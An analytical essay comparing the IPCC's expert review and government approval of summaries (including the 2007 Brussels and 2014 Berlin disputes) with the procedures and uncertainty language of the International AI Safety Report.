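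Outsiders have trouble checking how well review editors did their job. *Downloads*, the IPCC's page of drafts and review materials for the mitigation report, links to three generations of drafts, the comments and replies, corrections, and the changes that authors made to chapters after approval, but not to the review editors' reports. One editor's statement on the 2007 impacts report was mainly "yes" answers to printed questions, and the page doesn't show whether later editors had to write more.

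Palutikof and colleagues cite guidance from Working Group I in the sixth cycle that asked review editors to report any sections that seemed "under-reviewed", so there is some reason to think that editors did so. If the IPCC published these reports beside the comments, a reader could start with the disputes that the editors thought important instead of searching through 3,000 rows of a spreadsheet. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council proposed that editors summarise the most significant issues, which would have served the same purpose.

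### Who reviews

Anyone with relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, but most reviewers come from rich countries. The table gives Palutikof and colleagues' figures for Working Group III in the two cycles before the 2022 report.

| Expert reviewers, Working Group III | Fourth assessment | Fifth assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | 468 | 836 |
| Number of countries | 52 | 66 |
| From developed countries | 87% | 83% |
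| From Australia, Canada, the UK and the US | 26% | 34% |
| From developing countries | 13% | 17% |

The number of reviewers from developing countries more than doubled, from 59 to 141. But 50 of the 141 came from China and India, and the other developing countries averaged about two and a half each. The share from the four English-speaking countries grew faster than the share from developing countries. Reviewers have to read and comment in English, which probably explains part of this.

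Personal contacts also seem to affect who registers as a reviewer. A Dutch scientist co-chaired Working Group III for the fourth assessment, when 61 of its reviewers came from the Netherlands. In the fifth, which had a German co-chair, the number of Dutch reviewers fell to 21 and the number of German reviewers rose from 30 to 77. Two countries are limited evidence, but the pattern is consistent with people registering because someone they know asks them to.

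Much less is known about reviewers' gender and discipline. Edwards says that most are men. The IPCC's annex of expert reviewers for the mitigation report lists each reviewer's name, affiliation and country. A researcher could guess disciplines from affiliations, but country is the only reviewer characteristic that Palutikof and colleagues analyse. Their study therefore doesn't show whether, for example, economists reviewed the chapters on finance and engineers reviewed the ones on industry, or whether some findings had no reviewer from the relevant field.

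The number of comments also overstates how much outside scrutiny a chapter receives. Roughly a tenth of Working Group III's reviewers in the earlier cycles had another role in the same assessment, such as lead author. In four chapters of the fifth Working Group II report, staff of the Technical Support Unit wrote an average of 25% of the comments. The chapter on Central and South America received only 391 comments on its first draft, almost half of them from the unit. Its staff know the IPCC's rules well and may catch misused uncertainty terms that an outside expert would miss, but they work for the co-chairs who are responsible for the report. Not every Working Group uses its staff this way.

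### What reviewers comment on

Palutikof and colleagues divided each Working Group II chapter into twenty equal parts and counted the comments on each. On average, 35% of comments concerned the first quarter of a chapter, 61% the first half and 18% the last quarter. Reviewers concentrate on the executive summary and the opening pages, but comments still declined through the chapter when the researchers excluded the summaries.

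This matters for confidence ratings because a chapter's key findings appear in the executive summary at the front, while the traceable accounts behind them are scattered through later sections. Reviewers may therefore examine a rating closely but pay little attention to the passage meant to justify it. The researchers rightly add that fewer comments do not always mean worse review, since good text needs less correction. Many comments do not guarantee good review either, since the passage on Himalayan glaciers received sixteen on its second draft and was still published with the error.

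Reviewers give some topics more attention than their place in the chapter warrants. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, took up a page and a half in the first draft of a chapter on risks in the fifth assessment. It received 53 comments, or about 35 a page, compared with an average of 10 a page for the chapter.

Two people sorted the comments on four chapters of the same report by subject to find out whether the comments were useful. They began with ten categories but merged them into five because they disagreed too often about where a comment belonged. Science was the subject of 48% of the comments on the first drafts and 54% on the second. Another 13% and 10% were minor, a category that covered typing errors, praise, and requests for policy recommendations that the IPCC cannot make. Overall, about 70% concerned science, references or policy relevance, and the researchers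 infer that the comments were useful for the scientific development of the chapters.

That conclusion is a little generous. The categories record the subject of a comment, not its quality, so a poor comment about science still counts as science. Palutikof and colleagues also did not study the report authors' replies, which they say would need another paper. The evidence for their overall verdict that the process is "fit for purpose" therefore covers what reviewers submitted, but not how the report authors responded. Several of the team had also helped run the assessments they studied, including Christopher Field, who co-chaired Working Group II in the fifth cycle.

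Their categories also put requests to add or correct uncertainty terms under policy, while a challenge to the evidence behind a statement would fall under science. As a result, nobody can tell from their figures how often reviewers dispute a confidence level. A researcher could find out fairly easily by searching the comments on the mitigation report, which are available as Excel files, for "confidence" and "likely", picking out the real objections, and comparing the wording in successive drafts.

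### Trivial comments and campaigns

Because reviewers nominate themselves and authors must answer every comment, anyone who registers can take up the authors' time. The total number of comments includes a smiling face made from a colon and a bracket, which the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII FOD CommentsResponses Chapter01* lists with the authors' reply, "Noted". It also includes a comment from Jim Skea, then co-chair of Working Group III, who called Chapter 4 satisfying and well written, and the chapter's authors thanked him.

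Such comments probably take up little of the authors' time. If minor comments were as common here as in the chapters that Palutikof and colleagues sampled, the first two rounds would have produced about 6,000 of them. At one minute each, replying would take about 100 hours, or six hours for each chapter team. The other 48,000 would take 8,000 hours at ten minutes each. These times are only assumptions, but most of the work clearly comes from comments that deserve an answer. Edwards found that many of them cited publications his team had not yet considered and then had to find and read. He describes the workload as a "very rude shock" to new authors, but also says that the review dramatically improved the draft.

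Organised campaigns could be a more serious problem. Palutikof and colleagues warn that groups that deny climate change could abuse the open system, though they do not describe a case. A campaign would waste time but have little other effect, because reviewers do not vote. Five hundred copies of an objection have no more formal weight than one, and authors could answer them all with the same sentence.

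Better software would help with this. According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), a survey of Working Group I authors, outdated tools added to the burden on authors and review editors. Authors worked on separate spreadsheets that someone then had to merge, and two authors sometimes answered the same comment by accident. Many asked for an online system where a team could collect and track its comments and replies.

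Restricting who can review could lose useful comments. Some very active reviewers of the Working Group I report had no scientific affiliation and had published nothing except blog posts or similar material, but Edwards says they occasionally found significant errors. Palutikof and colleagues add that stricter screening might exclude practitioners, such as people who run flood defences, whose knowledge seldom appears in journals. Edwards also expects that demanding stronger proof of expertise could provoke a backlash over transparency. Since the trivial comments seem to be only a small burden, the case for keeping the review open is strong.

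Publishing reviewers' names discourages abuse, but authors see the names while they are writing their replies, and Edwards suspects that they give more weight to comments from senior scientists and experienced IPCC authors. Sometimes this is reasonable, because such people often know more, but he finds that there is often no principled way to separate expertise from prestige. Palutikof and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to hide the names during the review and publish them at the end, as long as the IPCC tells reviewers this when they register.

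### Proposals for change

Palutikof and colleagues recommend changes at almost every stage of the review:

- Universities and regional science organisations should help to recruit reviewers, and the IPCC could offer incentives such as payment or access to journals.
- Each chapter could have a small group of reviewers who agree at the start to read every draft in full. The chapter's title page would name them, and they would meet the authors with a review editor in the chair.
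- Authors should keep to their page limits from the beginning, since drafts often run to nearly a hundred pages and reviewers give up halfway.
- Review editors should check that reviewers have covered every part of a chapter.
- The IPCC should put comments and replies in a searchable database, so that a reviewer can trace what happened to a comment through successive drafts. It should also publish an evaluation of the review for each assessment.

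The group of committed reviewers would help most in getting the last quarter of a chapter read. But it would give somebody the power to choose reviewers, which open registration avoids, so it should supplement the open review rather than replace it. The database would be the most useful to outsiders. Schleussner's question about net zero would still have received a vague reply, but anyone could have seen the authors' changes next to it.

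Training seems to increase participation somewhat. In 2018 a free online course for African reviewers covered the IPCC's special report on land. People registered in African countries then made up 16% of the report's expert reviewers. Leo Meyer, a co-author of the study who evaluated the course, estimated that about half of that 16% took part because of the course.

The IPCC's own discussion in early 2026 was narrower. The IPCC's paper for the March session in Bangkok attributes all five of the Bureau's comments on review editors to one member, Şiir Kılkış. She was concerned about the inconsistent number of editors per chapter and about editors who come from the same country or institution as a chapter's authors. She thought avoiding a shared institution and achieving geographical balance mattered more than the number of editors alone.

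The rule on institutions is easy to defend, because an editor may hesitate to tell a close colleague that a reply is inadequate. A strict rule on countries could backfire, because a small developing country may have only a few people qualified to work on a chapter, and if one became an author, the others could not serve as review editors for that chapter.

Editors are already supposed to help identify reviewers under the procedures, so the new part of Kılkış's suggestion about recruitment is the focus on topics with low confidence or little agreement. That focus would do less to catch overconfidence, which is often the more dangerous mistake. The likelihood of disappearance in the Himalayan glacier passage was "very high", so a search for low-confidence topics would have missed it. Editors could also look for high-confidence findings that few outsiders have commented on.

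Her third idea was that editors organise group reviews of particular topics to keep the number of comments manageable. Some reviewers have already worked this way. After a training session in Suva, Fiji, participants submitted joint comments on the sixth-cycle chapter about small islands, and *Engagement of early career researchers in collaborative assessments of IPCC reports* (2024) discusses similar efforts by younger scientists. A group can divide up a long chapter and send one clear comment instead of ten overlapping ones. But its members may talk one another out of a good objection, so they should remain free to comment individually.

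The Bureau forwarded twelve topics to the Panel, including the criteria and responsibilities of review editors. Malak Nory, another member, objected in writing afterwards that the number of editors was an operational matter that did not need to go to governments. A suggestion that the Bureaux select the expert reviewers themselves found no support, so the open system was not under threat. At Bangkok, the Panel deferred its review of the procedures and so decided nothing about review editors.

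Some of the proposals do not need a decision. Working Group III's new first draft is still out for expert review, and its review editors can recruit reviewers for neglected sections under their existing duties.

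## Government approval of the 2007 and 2014 summaries

Expert reviewers can only recommend changes to an IPCC report, but governments must approve every line of its Summary for Policymakers. In Brussels in April 2007, they deleted the confidence rating from a leading finding about the effects of climate change. In Berlin in 2014, figures that grouped countries by region or income were removed from the summary on mitigation.

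### How a session works

An approval session usually lasts a week. Kari De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes the process in the chapter on approval in De Pryck and Hulme's *Part IV* (2022). Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors and Bureau members on a podium. They go through the draft line by line, and any delegate may question the wording or propose another. The authors can defend the sentence, explain the evidence or offer a new version. A sentence is accepted when no one else asks to speak.

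The governments decide by consensus, so one persistent objection can hold up a sentence. Vogel, who took part in the Brussels session, told the Mail & Guardian that the plenary has to change a statement until everybody agrees and cannot just note a concern and move on.

If the plenary cannot agree, the chair can send the dispute to a contact group, which meets in a separate room, sometimes over several days. Two government delegates co-chair the group, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and both are supposed to stay neutral. The chair can also ask for a "huddle", an informal conversation at the back of the hall or in a corridor. Either way, any compromise goes back to the plenary.

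The summary must be consistent with the chapters, so authors have grounds to refuse a change that contradicts them. De Pryck adds that governments could hardly alter a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism. But authors are under strong pressure to compromise, and they have less protection against deletions, since leaving out a finding does not contradict the chapter. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the fifth assessment's Synthesis Report, the authors threatened to resign. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that the threat made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative".

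If no compromise is possible, the procedures allow a footnote recording the different views. Governments dislike seeing their names in a summary, so they usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead. On the last afternoon in Brussels, the IPCC's secretary presented a list of "trickle-back" changes to make the chapters consistent with the summary, and the Working Group accepted the chapters with the list attached.

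### "Very high confidence" in Brussels

The Brussels draft summary stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate changes, particularly rising temperatures, were affecting many natural systems on all continents and in some oceans. DeSmogBlog, a campaign site, printed the draft beside the approved version in *Taking the Heat out of Global Warming* (2007).

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) gives the most detailed account of the session. China, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted to lower the rating from at least nine chances in ten to "high confidence", which then meant about eight in ten. France, Germany, the UK, the US and others opposed changing the authors' rating. The UK suggested calling the effects "very likely" instead, but China opposed that too.

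The authors replied that several independent lines of evidence each supported the finding with high confidence. Because these lines agreed, the authors were much more confident in the finding than any one line would justify. Simple arithmetic supports this if the lines really are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the finding is true, and one line of evidence raises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A second line of the same strength multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A third raises the probability above 98%.

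China could have asked whether the lines were independent. The Bulletin reports only that its delegate said scientists in his delegation disagreed.

A contact group failed to settle the matter, which returned to the plenary early on Friday 6 April, after the session was due to end. The authors asked that, if the word "very" was removed, a footnote say they disagreed and still had very high confidence in the finding. They called it unprecedented for a government to question sound, widely used methods and then the authors' work, and asked to record a formal protest. Cynthia Rosenzweig of NASA filed the protest and walked out, but later returned and made peace, according to *Scientists*, an Associated Press report published by Fox News.

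The US then proposed deleting the confidence rating and keeping the rest of the sentence. The Daily Illini's *Climate report predicts poorest will suffer most from global warming changes* (2007) reports that this broke an hours-long deadlock. Japan asked for a footnote giving the authors' rating, and the authors strongly supported this. The approved summary has neither the rating nor the footnote.

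Other accounts differ on the details. In a newspaper interview that van Houcke (2007) reposted on a blog, Joel Smith, one of the drafting authors, said the authors had proposed moving "very high confidence" itself to a footnote. The Mail & Guardian lists Russia among the objectors. Greenpeace claimed, in a statement reposted by Pick-upau (2007), that governments had removed only the word "very". This was wrong, because the approved sentence, as quoted by the US Climate Change Science Program, contains no confidence term.

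China and Saudi Arabia did not get the lower rating, and the compromise arguably made the sentence stronger. In the approved version, observational evidence from all continents and "most oceans" simply "shows" that many natural systems are being affected. (By Smith's account, "most" had already replaced "some" before the deletion.) Someone who knew nothing about the dispute would probably read this as a plain fact, which is a stronger claim than a nine-in-ten chance. But readers could no longer see how confident the authors were, or that anyone had disputed that confidence.

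### Other ratings that changed

Delegates in Brussels also argued about the certainty of other findings. The table shows four cases from the Bulletin's account.

| Finding | Draft | Objection | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in marine and freshwater life | Very high confidence | China noted that two of the three examples had only high confidence | High confidence |
| Changes in rivers, lakes and other water systems | High confidence | The US preferred "emerging evidence" | A combination of both |
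| Himalayan glaciers | Would disappear, with a confidence rating | India wanted "recede" and medium confidence; Saudi Arabia questioned the rating | "Recede", with no rating |
| Climate change as an obstacle to the UN's development goals | A likelihood term | The US questioned it | "Could impede" them |

None of these changes raised the stated certainty. Switzerland's suggestion to add "likely" to a sentence about the net effects of larger changes in climate also failed. Some of the governments' objections were good ones, though the changes could be read as simply weakening the science. China's question about marine life was reasonable, because the authors had rated a general statement more highly than most of its examples. They could have answered with the same argument about independent evidence, but the Bulletin records no reply. Australia urged caution so that the IPCC would not seem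 overconfident, and the Working Group lowered the rating.

India was right about the glaciers. The US delegation also pointed to an apparent inconsistency in the underlying report about when the glaciers would disappear. The Bulletin gives the date as 2030, although the chapter's notorious sentence has 2035. So a government questioned the passage in the same week that the Working Group accepted the chapter, but the error remained in the chapter. The trickle-back did not require the authors to recheck the date, because "recede" in the summary does not contradict "disappear" in the chapter.

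Other questions made the text more precise. The draft stated that "more than 90%" of 29,000 series of observations were consistent with warming. China asked about the figure, and after the authors explained it, delegates agreed on "more than 89%". They also added a footnote on how the authors had selected the 29,000 from about 80,000 series in 577 studies. To make a table of future impacts clearer, the authors had removed its sources and confidence ratings. Many delegates wanted to trace the entries, so the final table has a column of references to the chapters.

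That table took five meetings of a contact group and at least eight drafts. A companion table on regions did not reach its contact group until after 8 pm on Thursday. The group spent two hours on Africa, and the plenary dropped the whole table the next morning. Governments also removed a box showing how much warming different emissions scenarios would bring by 2020, 2050 and 2080, so the remaining table no longer showed when the impacts might occur. According to Greenpeace, a senior scientist told the plenary this was an "act of scientific vandalism".

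The session closed 19 hours late, and the interpreters had gone home at two that morning. Martin Parry, the Working Group's co-chair, acknowledged that some material was cut because there was not enough time to work through it. A deadline helps delegations that want a passage removed, because they can keep objecting until the others need to finish, while the passage's defenders have to win everyone's agreement before then.

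### Income groups in Berlin

The best-known disputes at Working Group III's session in Berlin in April 2014 were about how to present emissions data, not about confidence ratings. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft summary with the approved version. The approved version lacked ten figure panels and three figures that sorted countries' emissions by region or income group, and its section on international cooperation had shrunk from 677 words to 233. De Pryck describes another conflict, over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked.

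Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several did not want the summary to affect their positions. The choice of categories in a graph could affect them, even if the graph was accurate. Suppose a country was poor in 1990 and has since reached middle income while tripling its emissions. If authors classify countries by their income in 1990, the increase appears under poor countries. If they use today's incomes, it appears under middle-income countries, and other governments can argue that this group should do more.

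The objectors therefore had a point that such a figure is not purely a scientific matter, but that does not mean the figures had to be removed. Authors could show the data under two classifications and explain the difference, which would give readers more information than either graph alone. However, governments would have to negotiate each extra version.

Authors disagreed publicly about what the cuts meant. De Pryck reports that some called the experience frustrating and suggested that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the Working Group, rejected that description in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. He would have liked more agreement, particularly on how to evaluate past climate policies, but considered the report and its summaries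 "firmly based on the science".

Both sides could be right, because Edenhofer was defending the text that remained and his critics were objecting to the deletions. Every sentence in a summary can be sound even if the choice of what to include favours certain governments. A deletion is also harder to notice than a lowered confidence rating, because it leaves nothing in the approved text for a reader to question.

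### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

Two disputes cannot show how approval normally changes a summary, so Mach and colleagues compared the drafts governments received with the approved versions of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. They counted words outside figures and tables, and calculated the ratio of words deleted to words added.

| Summary | Growth in length | Words deleted for every 100 added |
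|---|---|---|
| Working Group I, 2007 | 25% | 7 |
| Working Group II, 2007 (Brussels) | 17% | 47 |
| Working Group III, 2007 | 53% | 11 |
| Synthesis Report, 2007 | 31% | 17 |
| Working Group I, 2013 | 20% | 13 |
| Working Group II, 2014 | 25% | 12 |
| Working Group III, 2014 (Berlin) | 27% | 33 |
| Synthesis Report, 2014 | 35% | 9 |

Every summary grew during approval, so governments mostly add material or cause authors to add it. The two most famous disputes, in Brussels and Berlin, are poor guides to the typical session because those sessions stand out for their deletions. Word counts are a weak measure of a change's importance, however, since deleting "very high confidence" removed only three words.

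For the 2014 Working Group II summary, the researchers also classified each change by purpose. Of the 886 changes they found, the authors had made 598 before the session in response to written comments, and the other 288 were made during it. The earlier changes mostly improved clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The changes made during the session more often concerned policy relevance, the range of examples, or emphasis and balance.

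The study does not directly show whether approval changes confidence terms. The closest of its eleven categories is "degree of qualification", which applied to 55 changes before the session and 34 during it, or about 9% and 12%. The category could cover ordinary caveats as well as calibrated terms, and the totals do not distinguish stronger qualifications from weaker ones. But Mach and colleagues published the full list of changes, so another researcher could find every change to a confidence or likelihood term and check whether the term was raised or lowered.

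Someone else should probably do that work. Christopher Field, one of the study's four authors, had co-chaired the Working Group whose summary they classified, and they chose that summary because they knew it best. Their familiarity would have helped them understand a change, but another reader could see a loss of precision where they saw a gain in clarity.

### Ownership and its price

Yvo de Boer, the UN's top climate official in 2007, defended the changes made in Brussels by arguing that some governments would not have accepted the scientists' original wording or felt bound by it. After the changes, he said, "the countries are bound to this". Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the report and so had "full ownership of its contents".

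A government that has approved a finding should have difficulty disputing it in treaty negotiations, but approval commits governments less than Pachauri suggested. The United States approved the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, then stated in the meeting's report that its approval did not mean it endorsed all of the summary's findings. At that year's climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C.

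The claim that approval forces precise wording is partly true. The change from 90% to 89% supports it, but "could impede" does not, because almost anything could impede development. Wording vague enough for every government to accept may also be easy for readers to misunderstand. Delegates also worried about the confidence levels in a finding on extinctions, and they agreed that about 20 to 30% of the species assessed so far were "likely to be at increased risk of extinction" if warming exceeded 1.5 to 2.5°C. A small increase in risk would make that true. The Bulletin's own introduction restates this as these species "are likely to face extinction", which is far more alarming.

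Approval can also affect the text before the session begins. The authors Janzwood interviewed knew that governments would challenge their ratings, and he concluded that they may leave out a finding to avoid the argument. The prospect of a challenge can also make authors more careful. One said that having to consider confidence levels for the summary was a "reality check". Comparing drafts with the approved text would not reveal either effect.

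John Houghton, a former member of the IPCC's Bureau, wrote in 2007 that governments had made no changes to the summaries "for political or ideological reasons". His claim is hard to reconcile with the disputes in Brussels and Berlin. But a delegate's motive may matter less than whether the authors accepted the change for a reason they could have written in a traceable account, since a delegate with an oil industry to protect can still ask a good question about evidence. The authors evidently had such a reason for the 89%, but they had none for deleting the confidence rating, and said so.

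### What the public can see

The approved summary doesn't mark or explain its changes from the draft, though anyone with both texts can find them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports many of the reasons, naming the countries on each side and summarising their arguments. Readers learn much less about how a chapter team originally chose a rating.

The Bulletin gives the least detail about the informal consultations where delegates settled some of their disputes. It reports that the Himalayan wording changed "after informal consultations" but does not explain what persuaded anybody. Journalists normally have no access, and the Associated Press called its chance to watch the last three and a half hours in Brussels unusual. The Associated Press reported that "hundreds of millions" of potential flood victims in the original had become "many millions". In the Bulletin's account, the US tried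 to delete "millions more people", delegates considered "15 million", and they settled on "many millions more". The two accounts may refer to different drafts or sentences, so a reader cannot tell from them how far the estimate fell.

Rosenzweig told the Associated Press that the longer Technical Summary, which diplomats do not edit, contained "the real facts". Some researchers want the IPCC to draw more attention to it and the chapters. Others would move the most contentious political questions to a separate process outside the IPCC. The first idea is easier, but a minister who reads only the approved summary would still not see the authors' original rating.

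Japan's footnote would have solved that problem by letting governments keep their agreed sentence while showing readers what the authors thought. But a footnote in the summary also needs approval, so the delegations that objected to the rating could object to the footnote. To avoid this, governments would have to adopt a general rule, before the next dispute, that the authors' rating appears whenever the plenary removes or changes it.

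## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report assesses what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. It covers *general-purpose AI*, meaning systems that can perform many tasks, such as answering questions, producing images and writing computer code. About 100 experts contribute to each edition. They work much faster than IPCC authors, on a younger science, and no government has to approve what they write.

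When the UK government announced the report's guiding principles in February 2024, it said that best practice in initiatives such as the IPCC had inspired them. But the principles don't define terms for certainty or require writers to explain how they reached a rating.

### Who writes the report and who decides

Thirty countries agreed to support the International AI Safety Report at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, to lead it. The UK will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a UK government web page about the first edition. The secretariat's staff come from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

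Bengio's team has largely timed its reports to summits. It published an interim report in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 for one in Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026 for one in India. It also issued two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the project's principles and procedures, gives the chair more power than anyone has over an IPCC report. Bengio, the chair, appoints the writers and senior advisers and makes the final decision on the report's scope and wording. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which Bengio chairs and which should meet at least twice for each report. The secretariat collates the panel's comments, and Bengio decides anything the panel cannot agree on.

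Planning for the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), ran from February to July 2025. A team of more than 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers considered evidence published before December 2025, so the report took about a year from planning to publication, compared with three or four years for an IPCC report.

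The panel includes academics and officials. The UK government's July 2025 list of *International AI Safety Report* panel members includes a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website, count 29 nations, one fewer than before. An absent country loses the chance to comment, but panel members never had a veto.

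Neither companies nor governments could insist on a change to the report, but the UK government overstates this when it claims, on its page about the first edition, that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the first edition, and OpenAI joined them for the second. According to the same page, the writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed", which is a form of influence, and often a useful one.

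### A comparison with the IPCC

The table compares the two editions with the IPCC's process.

| | IPCC | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined certainty terms | Yes, for both confidence and likelihood | None in its introductory pages | None in its introductory pages or its sections on cyberattacks and biology |
| Account of each judgment | Expected for every key finding | Not required; writers should acknowledge the limits of evidence where relevant | Not required; sections describe gaps in the evidence |
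| Review rounds | Experts; experts and governments; governments alone on the summary | Panel feedback on drafts and a near-final version; companies and civil society also reviewed | Specialists on early drafts; panel, advisers, companies and civil society on a consolidated draft |
| Published comments | Yes, with the authors' replies | No provision; names of reviewing organisations | No provision; names of reviewing organisations and individuals |
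| Review editors | Two or three per chapter | None | None |
| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None | None |
| Recorded dissent | Footnotes possible but rare | Panel members may have differing views noted; no appendix of them | A general remark that contributors differ; no appendix of differing views |

The lack of published review comments matters most when a reviewer has an interest in the text. Several of the reviewing companies build the models whose risks the report assesses. Such a company might ask the writers to soften a sentence about its own safety tests, and it might be right, because the engineers who ran the tests may know things that nobody else does. Anyone could read the request and the reply if this happened at the IPCC, but readers of the International AI Safety Report learn only that the company was a reviewer.

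Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also had staff among the writers. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the IPCC has the same problem, but the IPCC also has review editors. For this report, the writers, the lead writers and Bengio decide which feedback to incorporate, and nobody outside that group has the job of checking their decisions.

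The report's rule on dissent is better than the IPCC's in one respect. Under the UK government procedures, a panel member who still disagrees with the near-final text must be offered a footnote or appendix noting the disagreement, whereas governments can block a footnote in an IPCC summary. The report's writers and senior advisers, who know the evidence best, do not have this right.

It is also unclear whether the rule still holds. The procedures formally cover only the interim report and the first edition, and they call for a review and update before any further report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, last updated in July 2025, still linked to the procedures and mentioned the option of recording dissent, so they probably also applied to the second edition.

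In the first edition, the contributors said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". This is candid but does not specify the questions. Under the principles, a report should give more detail, including where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The second edition often meets this standard in its detailed sections, which set out competing positions with references, but it does not identify which contributors hold them.

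Neither the disclaimer nor the list of contributors in the 2026 International AI Safety Report shows whose judgment a given sentence expresses. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government, though the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The list does not match writers to sections. An IPCC chapter, by contrast, names the authors who assigned its confidence ratings.

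Bengio also has strong views. He told Transformer in an interview that the pace of AI advances was "still much greater" than progress in managing the risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to respond. When he discussed the prospects for an international agreement, he made clear that he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. There is no sign that he has slanted the text towards his opinions, and more than a hundred people would be in a position to object if he did. But when one person has the final say on wording, a written record of the reasons for it would protect both him and his readers.

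Bengio once left a dated record of new evidence, in a signed note at the front of *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Writing on this first edition closed on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio wrote that o3 had passed a test that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to treat the risk assessments as older than the latest systems, and added that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information about o3's real-world capabilities. The note gives its date, its author, the new evidence and the limits of that evidence, which is more than most sentences in either edition provide.

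### "Likely" without a scale

The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses words such as "likely", but in their everyday sense. Its executive summary says that measures to manage risk "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". Under the IPCC's definition of "likely", this would allow a one-in-three chance that the measures prevent every incident. The same summary describes fraud and cyberattacks that have already happened, so the writers presumably consider some failures certain.

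The International AI Safety Report comes closest to the IPCC's practice in a table on cyberattacks. It rates AI systems "very likely" to have contributed to a rise in phishing and deepfakes for two reasons: the task is clearly within the systems' abilities, and several sources report that attackers use them for it. For online influence campaigns, it uses "likely" and gives only the second reason. A reader can therefore work out why one rating is higher than the other, but not what probability either term stands for. The report notes that phishing is outside the scope of the section containing the table and is included for comparison.

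Other statements rule out very little. The International AI Safety Report calls it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, which covers almost everything that could happen. The InterAcademy Council made the same complaint about some of the IPCC's 2007 findings.

Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific than in the first edition. They added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, and four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Bengio writes in his foreword that these should help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty. A numerical forecast can be checked later, but it records the forecasters' opinion, and readers still need to know how far the report's own writers share it.

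The principles give no reason for leaving out a scale. The closest thing to a reason is a remark in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) that research on general-purpose AI "is not yet settled science". The second edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so governments that act early may choose bad policies and those that wait may act too late. Both points are fair, but they are better arguments for a scale than against one, because the IPCC's terms include some meant for unsettled science, such as "limited evidence" and "very low confidence".

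Critics seem to have published little about how the report expresses uncertainty, perhaps because it gives them little specific to object to. China could challenge "very high confidence" in Brussels because the IPCC authors had stated a specific level of confidence.

### One finding, from press release to source

The report's finding on AI and biological weapons shows what a reader can and cannot reconstruct. It is one of the main points in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair. The wording of the finding changes between the press release and the report.

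| Where it appears | What the writers claim |
|---|---|
| Press release and list of key developments | Companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests "could not rule out" that their models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons |
| Executive summary | The same, but it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold people back |
| Opening of the biology section | AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, with substantial uncertainty about the practical effect |
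| Subheading within the section | Evidence that AI gives people real-world help is "mixed" |
| "Updates", near the end of the section | Studies and new tests suggest substantially more help than the internet alone, but larger studies need to confirm this |

The section documents the press release's claim about companies well. OpenAI activated extra safeguards for two of its products as a precaution because it lacked definitive evidence either way. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 after testing did not show that the model had reached the relevant threshold but could not rule it out. A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 triggered an early warning under the company's own safety rules.

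Governments also want to know whether the models do help novices. "Could not rule out" is true whether the writers think the probability is 5% or 90%. Only the last row of the table indicates which answer they lean towards, and it appears several pages into the section.

The finding is based on two main kinds of source. The first is the *benchmark*, a standard set of questions that researchers put to an AI system. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists on written problems about laboratory work with viruses. The second is the *uplift study*, in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it with only another resource, such as the internet. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups.

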